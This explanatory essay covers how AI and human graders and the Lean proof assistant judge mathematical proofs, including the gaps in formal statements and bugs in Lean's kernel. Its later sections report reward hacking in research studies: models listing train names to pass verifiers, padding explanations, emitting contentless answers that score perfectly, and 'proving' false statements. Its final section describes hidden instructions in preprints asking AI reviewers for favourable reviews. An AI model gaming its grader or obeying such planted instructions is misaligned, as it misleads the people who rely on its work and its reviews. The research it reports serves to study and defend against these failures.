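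Language models also wrote the marking schemes in both studies. Experts judged about 85% of those in ProofBench to be reasonable and of high quality. A problem captain might save time by starting from a model's draft, but would need to find and fix the other 15%.

Repeated marking by the same model has helped much less. The median of five o3 marks had an average error of 0.93 points, compared with 0.98 for a typical single run. Mahdavi and colleagues found no consistent gain from averaging repeated runs, except with one kind of scheme. These results fit the earlier findings on pooling graders, in which a model often repeated its own mistakes.

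Asking a grader to reconsider has not worked reliably either. When o3 criticised its first assessment and then gave a final verdict, its average error fell from 1.11 to 1.06 points, a change too small to mean much. Asking the grader to list errors before giving a mark helped o4-mini but made o3 worse.

Some contests let markers give credit for approaches that the scheme doesn't cover. In Ma and colleagues' tests, this discretion helped only the strongest grader, o3, which was more accurate when it could match an unusual argument to equivalent items in the scheme. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when told to follow the scheme literally. Literal marking puts proofs that take a new route at a disadvantage, so a weaker grader should pass them to a person.

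A marking scheme can also mislead a grader. When Ma and colleagues examined some of ProofGrader's worst errors, they found that it had given too many points to proofs that followed the scheme's structure or used advanced techniques, even when a central claim was false.

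## What does a proof assistant settle?

A proof assistant such as Lean gives no credit for confident wording or a familiar structure, but the author has to write both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. This Lean file is about the earlier problem of finding every prime *p* for which *p*² + 2 is also prime:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem only_three (p : ℕ) (hp : Nat.Prime p)
    (h : Nat.Prime (p ^ 2 + 2)) : p = 3 := by
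  sorry

theorem less_than_four (p : ℕ) (hp : Nat.Prime p)
    (h : Nat.Prime (p ^ 2 + 2)) : p < 4 := by
  have h3 := only_three p hp h
  omega

#print axioms less_than_four
```

The first line loads Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. In each theorem, the statement is everything between the name and `:=`, and the proof comes after `by`. The statement of `only_three` is that if *p* and *p*² + 2 are both prime, then *p* is 3. This theorem has no proof yet, because `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing one. The proof of `less_than_four` uses `only_three` to get *p* = 3, then calls `omega`, a program for simple arithmetic, to conclude that *p* is less than 4.

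Programs like `omega` are called tactics. A tactic looks for a proof and writes it out in Lean's basic logic, and the kernel, a much smaller program, checks it. If a bug makes a tactic write an invalid proof, the kernel should reject it, so users don't have to trust the tactics or the AI system that chose them.

When a proof assistant's kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. Someone still has to check that these are the right ones.

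### Placeholders and axioms

According to Lean's reference manual, the editor shows two blue ticks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. The ticks would appear beside `less_than_four`, even though it depends on a theorem that nobody has proved. The last line of the file reveals this gap by listing every axiom that `less_than_four` uses, directly or through other theorems. The list includes `sorryAx`, which Lean inserts wherever an author writes `sorry`.

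A finished proof should use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. These are a form of the axiom of choice (`Classical.choice`), a rule that equivalent statements are equal (`propext`), and a rule for treating related objects as equal (`Quot.sound`).

An author could also declare `only_three` as a new axiom. The file would then contain no `sorry`, but `only_three` would appear in the list. A reader can find every such assumption without reading the proof, whereas in an ordinary proof someone has to notice each gap.

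### Why counting lemmas can mislead

Lean accepts or rejects a proof as a whole, with no partial credit. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) point out in *FormalRewardBench* that this makes training harder. A proof that fails only at the last step gets the same zero as one whose whole approach was wrong, so the model learns nothing from problems it can almost solve.

Researchers have tried to get more information out of failed attempts. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) rewards individual steps, but treats every step after the first error as wrong. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) tried rewarding proofs according to the number of steps and how much each step accomplished, with no obvious improvement. *LeanMarathon* (2026) instead counts finished pieces, and reports that its system proved 258 lemmas and theorems from two research papers.

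Counts like this can rank unfinished proofs badly. Suppose two authors split the prime-number problem into lemmas:

| Author | Proved | Left as `sorry` | Share proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | *p*² + 2 is not prime when *p* is 2, 5, 7 or 11 (four lemmas) | *p*² + 2 is not prime for any prime *p* above 11 | 4 of 5 |
| Emil | If *p* is not a multiple of 3, then *p*² + 2 is | A prime that is a multiple of 3 must be 3; *p*² + 2 is more than 3 for every prime *p* | 1 of 3 |

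Dora has proved a larger share of her lemmas and has fewer placeholders. But her one placeholder contains the whole difficulty, while Emil could fill both of his in a few minutes. Emil could also halve his number of placeholders by combining them into one lemma, without proving anything new.

The missing lemma may even be false. If Kempe had written his proof of the four-colour theorem in Lean, he might have proved everything except the claim that two colour swaps are safe together. That claim would have remained as a placeholder that nobody could fill, because it is false.

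A placeholder at least marks exactly what is missing. An expert can read the unproved lemma and judge whether it is routine, which is a better basis for partial credit than any count.

Lean could do only part of the marking at the 2024 IMO. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, but people first translated the problems into Lean, and human judges awarded the points. Together with a separate system for geometry, AlphaProof scored 28 out of 42, which Lean's website describes as a silver-medal performance. It got 7 points on each of four problems and none on the other two. A system that submits only complete formal proofs will tend to get either 7 or 0 on each problem.

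### Judging formal proofs without running Lean

A language model could in principle judge how good a failed formal proof is. Ulusan and colleagues tested a simpler skill, whether models can tell a correct Lean proof from an incorrect one without running Lean. They made 250 pairs of proofs for olympiad-level problems. Some of the wrong proofs differed from a correct one in a single detail. Others contained common mistakes, had comments defending the faulty reasoning, or were long and looked sophisticated. The rest were Python code instead of Lean proofs.

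Except in the Python group, Lean had accepted every correct proof and rejected every wrong one. The researchers therefore didn't need human markers to decide which proofs were right.

Each model took two tests. In the first, it scored the two proofs separately and had to give the correct one a higher score. In the second, it saw the proofs side by side twice, with their order swapped, and had to choose the correct one both times. Random guessing would pass the second test 25% of the time.

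| Model | Scored separately | Compared in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 59.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.9% | 39.7% |
| Gödel-Prover-V2-32B | 36.4% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 13.7% | 9.4% |

The last two models specialise in writing Lean proofs, but they weren't good at judging them. DeepSeek's model chose the correct proof 94.9% of the time when it came first and only 9.8% of the time when it came second, so it was mostly choosing whichever proof it saw first. Claude Opus 4.5 had a milder form of the same bias (85.0% against 69.7%). When comparing proofs in both orders, it did worst on the pairs that differed in one detail, getting 46% right. Even on the Python pairs, where one candidate was not a Lean proof, it got only 72% right.

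All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. But Lean can check whether a complete Lean proof is correct, so there is little reason to ask any model. A model would be more useful for judging which of two failed proofs is closer to working, but Ulusan and colleagues didn't test that.

### Proving the wrong statement

Even a complete proof of `only_three` would solve only part of the original problem, because it would rule out every prime except 3 without showing that 3 works. When a problem asks for an answer, the answer can also be provably right but only restate the question. Someone could answer this one with "the set of all primes *p* for which *p*² + 2 is prime" and easily prove in Lean that the answer is right, so a person has to object that it isn't really an answer.

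Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has worked on Lean for years, gives a different example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He writes Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for any natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and any exponent *n* of 3 or more. This is false in Lean, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the definition but would not accept a proof of the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because a prover may then find a proof.

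*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a library of open problems written in Lean and sorts unfaithful statements by the source of the error. Sometimes the translator gets a clear problem wrong. Sometimes the written problem leaves out details, such as the exclusion of trivial cases, that every expert would assume. And sometimes the written problem isn't what its author intended. After several attempts to formalise Erdős problem 978, which concerns the values of a polynomial, people found that the question itself needed extra conditions.

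Another Erdős problem, number 124, shows what can happen when nobody notices such a fault in time. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, proved the formal version in Lean within hours. The news soon reached a Lean discussion forum in the thread Nguyễn (2025), *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, where Buzzard replied within an hour that someone who knew the problem should confirm the statement before "everyone goes crazy".

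The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, explained that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis. Without it, the problem followed from a known result. Boris Alexeev, who had run Aristotle on the problem, thought the formal version matched the written one, or was slightly stronger. So the proof was valid and the translation may well have been faithful, but the problem as written was much easier than the one Erdős had intended.

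Lean code can also prove less than the paper it comes with. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of its mathematics papers. According to Buzzard, about 38 of these formal versions don't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but someone who knew only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have thought that Lean had checked the conjecture.

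### The formal proof may not be the written one

Suppose someone grades an AI-written proof by having another AI system translate it into Lean. If Lean accepts the translation, the theorem has a proof, but the original text may still be wrong.

This happened with *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026). ChatGPT had drafted a proof that relied on the false assumption that a function never gave two inputs the same output. While formalising the proof, Aristotle replaced the function with one that worked. The mathematicians discovered the gap only after Lean had accepted the corrected proof, and had to translate the Lean code back into ordinary language to see what Aristotle had done.

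This is an excellent outcome for anyone who wants the theorem, but a false pass for anyone grading ChatGPT's draft. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to its written proof either. The objection concerns the match between the two proofs, so the formal theorem can still be true.

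To grade the written proof itself, someone has to compare it with its formal translation at the steps that matter most. A grader could also ask the translating system to report every change it had to make.

### A false proof that passed two checkers

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. The conjecture is an open problem about what happens when one repeatedly halves even numbers and replaces each odd number *N* with 3*N* + 1. Kumar's proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof three days later to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

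People who doubt a Lean proof can run it through nanoda, a separate checker by Chris Bailey. Kumar's proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, by exploiting an unrelated bug in it. Bailey had already fixed that bug in the current version, so anyone who checks proofs this way needs to keep both programs up to date.

The logician Lawrence Paulson took the case as evidence that separate checkers are not worth the effort. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no separate checker that had caught a false proof accepted by a proof assistant's own kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used an AI system to find several more mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes came from deliberate testing, not from proofs anyone was relying on, but they show that a second checker can catch errors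 the first one misses.

By September, AI testing had found three more ways to make the kernel accept false proofs, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). In October, Lean began to include two checkers that come with proofs of their own reliability. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close supervision by the developer Joachim Breitner. Claude also proved that con-leche's method can't accept a false theorem if the set theory behind the proof is consistent. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still cause errors, so Breitner used AI to make a second version, con-ron, in another programming language.

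Merely compiling a Lean file can also run other commands on the user's computer, including ones that delete files. For proofs that may be malicious, Lean's manual recommends a tool called comparator. A trusted person writes a file that contains only the theorem's statement. Comparator compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, and exports it to be checked outside the sandbox. It then checks that the theorem and all its definitions match the trusted file, that the proof uses only the permitted axioms, and that the kernels accept it. Comparator still depends on the kernels being correct, so the July bug could get past it too.

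Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are distributed. It states that, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero of the function has real part 1/2.

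The proof has 17 million lines, far too many to read. But a person can read the formal statement, which is very short if they already trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. The statement excludes the input 1, where mathematicians leave the zeta function undefined but Lean has to give it some value.

Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof appeared. As with an IMO marking scheme, nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the solution.

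A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully checked Mathlib's version. |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof. |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two tools matched its theorem to a separate file that imported only Mathlib. |
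| Is the proof valid? | The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted the exported proof. |

Andrew Sutherland of MIT posted his own results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). The proof used only the three standard axioms. Nanoda took 28 minutes to check it on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took a little over three minutes on 64. Some older checkers neither accepted nor rejected the proof. The version of con-leche that came with Lean, for instance, didn't support one kind of definition in the proof, but a newer version accepted the proof.

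Claude helped find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code. A checker follows fixed rules, and anyone can rerun it on the files Sutherland published, so this overlap is less worrying than it would be if the checks were the opinions of a language model, which often repeats its own mistakes. Bailey's nanoda, which is independent of con-leche, also accepted the proof.

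Nobody had to understand the proof to certify it. The Lean and Mathlib communities are looking forward to mathematicians explaining the proof's new ideas. A referee might have asked the author for that explanation before publication.

### What formalising 15,000 pages found

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetries, much as primes are of whole numbers. The proof that the list of these groups is complete fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, and about a hundred mathematicians contributed to it. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced that its staff and dozens of AI agents had formalised the whole proof in 24 days. The result is 43.1 million lines of Lean.

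*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) reports that most of the problems found in the published proof were minor, such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables, and missing conditions. But the formal proof had to depart from the published one in a noteworthy way in 34 places, or about once every 440 pages.

The most serious problem affected a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the steps in the classification. A press report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), traces it to a 1986 proof by Walter, which relied on a claim that fails for the group PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification, and proved a new theorem to get around the problem.

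This error lasted about forty years, far longer than Kempe's. The specialists who trusted the classification were still right about the result. This suggests that mathematicians can judge a theorem well without checking every line, at least when many people have studied and used it for decades.

Axiom's proof is also harder to certify than Alpöge's, because its statement is much longer. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups, most of which Mathlib doesn't yet contain. As of November, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups' definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

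That evidence is better than it may sound. If Axiom had defined the wrong group in place of a sporadic one, the sporadic group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and Lean should have rejected any proof. But this argument can't rule out a definition that is too broad. If one item on the list covered groups it shouldn't, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove.

### Cost and coverage

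Formalising a major proof used to take years. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to pack spheres, later led the effort to formalise his proof. He writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) that this took about 20 work-years and produced 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines.

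AI has made formal proofs much quicker to write, but they are so long that checking them takes a lot of computing power. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile the Fermat proof on his own machine. He told Anthropic he couldn't vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, so the company lent him a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Some of the length is unnecessary. Hales reports that after an AI system formalised a proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, pruning cut the code from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. De Moura expects libraries of more than a billion lines, and says the current way of rechecking proofs with separate kernels won't work at that size.

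Lean is also easier to use in some areas of mathematics than in others. Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions, but still lacks many of the concepts that researchers use. One attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, took over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. An author who has to write that many definitions could easily get one wrong, and a person has to check them all.

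Lean doesn't check everything a referee would consider, such as whether a proof credits its sources. If ProofCouncil had written its uncredited adaptation of Schwartz's proof in Lean, the proof could have passed every check.

When the statements are short, a few people can check the work of many AI systems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom test AI systems on 68 open conjectures, which the systems must prove or disprove in Lean. Bloom, a mathematician, chose 50 of the formal statements from an existing library. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and he reviewed each one. After that, Lean could mark any number of attempts without his help. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. Some attempts at the other 97% may be very promising, but the score doesn't show how many.

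## What happens when the author is very fluent or writes to pass the grader?

Good prose has no effect on Lean's kernel, but people and language models read ordinary proofs as text, so the writing can affect the marks they give. An author may write well without meaning to mislead. A developer may train an AI system, or select from its outputs, to get high marks, and the text will then suit the grader whether or not the mathematics is right. An author may also try to deceive the grader.

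Graders often can't tell from the text alone whether a false step after the word "clearly" is an honest mistake, a habit that earned the model high marks in training, or deliberate deception. Honest authors make errors without regard to the grader, so testing the grader on ordinary proofs gives a fair estimate of how many of their errors it will miss. Selection in training and deception both favour errors that the grader misses, so the same test overestimates the grader's reliability in those cases.

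### An equation that meant nothing

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees to rate two pieces of research from 0 to 100 based on their abstracts. One was about food sharing among islanders who fish and hunt turtles, and the other about how a criminal record affects job applicants. For each participant, one abstract ended with an extra sentence that announced a mathematical model and gave an equation. The equation came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and its symbols referred to nothing in either abstract.

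| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology gave no credit for the equation, presumably because they could see that it was out of place, though Eriksson did not test that explanation. The effect was no weaker among the most experienced readers, who had read over 100 research reports, than among people who had read 10 to 100.

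This is a reason to give a proof to a marker who knows the subject, not just one with academic experience. But the participants earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work and judged abstracts, not proofs. A marker who works through a proof line by line has more chances to notice that an equation adds nothing to the argument.

Early essay-scoring programs gave high scores much more easily. They estimated an essay's quality from features that a program can measure. Perelman explains in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that he built the BABEL Generator to show that students could get a high score by putting these features into any essay, however incoherent. He reports on his website page *BABEL Generator* that the generator's gibberish consistently did well on several commercial systems. One was the testing company ETS's e-rater, which supplied one of the two scores for essays in the Graduate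 Record Exam.

Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), researchers at ETS, note that people easily recognise BABEL essays as nonsense because the sentences have so little to do with each other. They developed a way for e-rater to flag these essays. But a filter for one generator's essays may not catch another's.

### Model judges and false statements

Language models follow an argument far better than those programs did, but they can still give high marks to nonsense. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five models write proofs for 272 university-level problems. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking the proofs from 0 to 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark. Seven models then marked the same proofs, using marking schemes the experts had refined.

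| Grader | Share of all proofs passed | Share of failed proofs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

The last column covers the proofs that the experts failed. By these figures, about one in six of GPT-5.2 Pro's passes went to such a proof. Some of those proofs had only a small mistake, which earns 0.75 on the experts' scale. The models are about a year old, and newer ones probably do better.

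The most worrying cases involve problems that asked for a proof of something false. In one algebra problem, some solvers "proved" the false statement by claiming that polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain, a property that holds for polynomials in one variable but not two. The experts gave these proofs 0 because the solvers had not noticed that the statement was false, but nearly every model judge gave them 0.9.

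Judges also marked down solvers who noticed that a problem was flawed. Another problem concerned minimum spanning trees, which are sets of links with the smallest total weight that connect every point in a network. Solvers had to prove that a network has only one such tree exactly when two conditions hold, but one of the conditions isn't necessary. Some solvers pointed this out and gave a counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 judged the counterexample valid but gave 0.75, a fail, because the solver had not proved the stated claim. Gemini 3 Pro gave 0.9, deducting 0.1 for the same reason, although it called the solver's insight "superior to the flawed problem statement".

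A model trained on marks like these would learn to invent a proof, which scores higher than saying the problem is wrong. Gonzalez and colleagues give these cases as examples and don't measure how common they are. But in MathArena's tests with altered theorems, many models usually claimed to prove false statements, so graders are likely to meet such proofs.

GPT-5.2 Pro even gave 0.25 or 0.5 to responses that contained only the problem and an error message. It wrote in its explanation that there was no proof, but gave credit for restating the problem. The judges had to give a mark before explaining it, which may have made their marking worse. But when the researchers also let them write an analysis, the judges often identified serious flaws and still gave generous marks.

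The human marks weren't always strict either. One problem asked for a geometric construction that a known theorem rules out, at least in most cases. An expert called one model's answer wrong but still gave it 0.75. Partly because the problem was so hard, another expert gave 0.5 to an answer that "should not be considered a proof".

Gonzalez and colleagues also tested whether judges prefer proofs that look mathematical. The amount of mathematical typesetting in a proof had a correlation of 0.17 with Qwen 2.5 Max's marks and 0.16 with Llama's, but −0.04 with those of GPT-5.2 Pro, whose marks were closest to the experts'. If good proofs tended to contain more formulas, GPT-5.2 Pro's marks should have shown a positive correlation too, so the other two judges probably gave some credit for appearance. The effect was small, since a correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation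 in marks.

### Can a grader see past the style?

A grader could try to reduce the influence of style by hiding who wrote the proof, rewriting it in plain language, or naming the first error before giving a mark.

Hiding the author's name removes the effect of reputation, but graders can still see the style. First Proof's anonymous grading can't show how much anonymity helps, because it had no comparison group. Anonymity would have changed little in Gonzalez and colleagues' study. After they allowed for each proof's quality, the average effect of the grader sharing a model family with the author was between −0.014 and +0.033 on the 0-to-1 scale.

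The evidence on rewriting is better. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) studied process reward models, which score a solution step by step. The researchers trained a small language model on competition problems, using the score from one of these reward models as its only reward. Its average score on new problems rose from 0.246 to 0.641, although it never got more than about 4% of the training problems right. When another model reworded the small model's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average score fell to 0.472.

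So about 43% of the gain came from the wording. The other 57% remained when the solutions were in plain language, even though nearly all of them were worthless. Rewording is therefore useful for testing how much the wording affects the grade, but it leaves most of the gain in place.

Rewording solutions from models that had not trained against the grader changed most scores by less than 0.1. A large drop in score after rewording may therefore mean that the author has adapted to the grader. A rewriter can accidentally repair a broken proof, as Aristotle did when it translated ChatGPT's proof into Lean, so someone has to check that the mathematics stayed the same.

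Asking a grader to name the first error may make it read more closely, but the grader can still ignore that error when it assigns the mark. In one case from QEDBench, GPT-5.2 Pro correctly explained that a construction failed for a whole range of values, then gave it half marks. Naming the error may have no effect on the result unless the marking rule ties the mark to it, for example by capping the mark when the grader names a fatal error.

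A grader also has to check whether the text proves anything, because text can prove nothing and still contain no errors. One of Tiwari and colleagues' reward models was designed to find the first wrong step. A language model trained against it stopped doing mathematics and wrote only one sentence, saying it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence contained no wrong step, so it got a perfect score.

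None of these results measures how many fewer false passes graders give when they must name the first error. A fair test would have the same graders mark the same proofs with and without that requirement. It should include many correct proofs, because a grader who has to name an error may invent one.

### Fifty attempts at one grader

Selection can defeat a good grader even if nobody trains the author. Suppose a grader passes 90% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones. If a share *p* of the submissions is correct, the share of passes that are correct is

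$$\frac{0.9p}{0.9p + 0.05(1-p)}$$

When half the submissions are correct, about 95% of the proofs that pass are correct. When only 2% of submissions are correct, that share falls to 27%, so nearly three in four passes go to wrong proofs, even though the grader's error rates are the same. Someone who tested the grader on a balanced set of proofs and then used it on very hard problems would trust it far too much.

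Now suppose an author can't solve the problem but submits fifty wrong proofs. If the grader's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

Fourteen attempts are enough to raise the chance above one half. If all fifty proofs contain the same error and the grader treats that error the same way every time, the author gains nothing by repeating it. But an author who varies the errors and sees the marks can do better than these figures, because it can reuse whatever passed.

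When 2% of submitted proofs are correct, 27% of the proofs that one grader passes are correct. Requiring a pass from a second, independent grader raises that share to 87%. If the second grader instead passes half of the wrong proofs that the first passed, the share rises only to 40%.

Real graders are probably closer to the second case. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a finding that nine leading model judges together provide about as much information as two independent votes. It also cites a verifier that, working without a reference answer, rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. If a grader passed 90% of correct proofs and 83% of wrong ones, a pass would raise the chance that a proof was correct from 2% to 2.2%.

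### Training an author on a grader's marks

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more common. If the grader consistently rewards a mistake, the model will tend to make it more often.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of mistake a grader makes matters more than how often it makes it. Random mistakes mostly slow learning down, because the model can't trigger them. Mistakes the model can trigger are much worse. In one experiment they describe, researchers made a checker accept any answer that contained a particular word. The model trained with that checker had an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a clean checker.

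In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) show how this can happen without anyone planting the fault. They gave models puzzles that describe the cars of several trains and state which trains go east. The model has to find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual verifier checks only whether the rule gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without explaining why they go east.

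To catch this, the researchers renamed the trains and cars after the model had answered. Renaming breaks a list of names but not a real rule, such as one about red cars. GPT-5 and other models that had been trained on automatically checked answers sometimes gave lists, while GPT-4o and the other models without such training never did. GPT-5-mini gave no lists at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some of GPT-5's lists were worded to look like rules, and a person skimming them might have accepted them.

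These models differ in many other ways, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of the same model, one with the usual verifier and one with the renaming verifier. The first copy increasingly gave answers that passed on the original puzzles but failed after renaming, while the gap between original and renamed puzzles stayed close to zero for the second. The experiment used logic puzzles, not proofs, but a proof that checks five primes and claims the result for all of them has the same fault as an answer that lists individual trains instead of stating a rule.

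Padding is another way to exploit a grader. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a model to explain why a security program had allowed or blocked a request. They could calculate exactly which facts had mattered, so they knew the true quality of every explanation. One grader checked only whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision, and took no points off for irrelevant ones. Late in training, the model cited about eight facts when three were enough. The grader's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Olympiad marking schemes that give no points for busy work protect against this.

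A language model used as a judge did no harm in this experiment, because it still ranked better explanations above worse ones. Before training, the researchers measured how often each grader preferred the worse of two explanations. The grader that ignored padding chose the worse one 21% of the time, and one that checked only the final decision did no better than chance. A developer could test a proof grader the same way, using pairs of proofs of known quality. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a grader to see when a model in training begins to exploit them.

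A detailed marking scheme doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, with a grader that ticked off separate criteria. At regular intervals, they measured what share of the criteria the grader had newly marked as satisfied were unanimously rejected by three stronger judges.

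| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

The weak and strong graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or implied something without stating it. A proof grader makes the second mistake when it fills a gap for the author.

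Even with the strong grader, judges who worked without the criteria preferred the model's answers from before training. Most of the gains came from including more of the required items, while the answers became less accurate, less relevant and less concise. The grader had mostly applied the scheme correctly, but the scheme left out things that matter.

Training against a grader can also work well. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes a small model that was trained to write proofs using marks from a model grader. Its scores rose in training and on two separate collections of proof problems. To confirm a gain like this, a developer needs marks from people or from a grader that played no part in the training.

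### Proving a slightly different problem

An author can pass a careless grader with a correct proof of the wrong statement. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models it used on research problems did this repeatedly. A model might add an assumption, weaken the conclusion, or prove a special case and present it as the whole theorem.

A proof of a weaker claim can look like a proof of a stronger one when the two differ mainly in word order. For example, "some key opens every door" is a much stronger claim than "for every door, some key opens it". UCLA's weaker theorem in First Proof was a similar case. The model may have misread the problem or switched to the easier version because that earned more reward, but the remedy is the same in both cases.

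QED is a system of AI agents that write and check proofs. Its checker first compares the original problem word by word with the statement the proof establishes, and rejects any discrepancy. It then checks that the proof is complete, looks up each cited theorem, and examines how the parts fit together. Only a proof that passes these checks gets a line-by-line check. The author must also mark the hardest original steps and write them out in full, which makes it harder to hide a missing idea among routine details.

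When GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the proofs, it accepted 17 of 214, and experts in each field agreed that all 17 were correct. This is a very good result, especially because An and colleagues had earlier found that a model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, even when it checked them in a separate session. The detailed checks may have made up for that weakness.

Seventeen proofs are still a small sample. If one in six of the checker's acceptances were wrong, there would be about a 5% chance that all 17 were right. The result also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct. QED can use such a strict checker because it can always write another proof.

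### Hidden instructions in papers

In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 preprints, whose lead authors came from 14 institutions. The instructions asked for favourable reviews, and the authors had formatted them so that people wouldn't notice them. A language model can still read such text, and may treat it as an instruction from its user instead of as part of the paper.

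One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules. But an instruction to praise the paper also benefits the author if the AI follows it, whereas a neutral marker in the text would only reveal that the reviewer used AI.

The organisers of ICML 2025 declared it scientific misconduct to hide an instruction in a paper to win a favourable review. They did not accept the excuse that reviewers weren't allowed to use AI to write reviews, and compared the practice to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one. They made an exception for hidden text that only detects AI use, and ICML's 2026 organisers used such text to catch reviewers who had broken their promise not to use AI.

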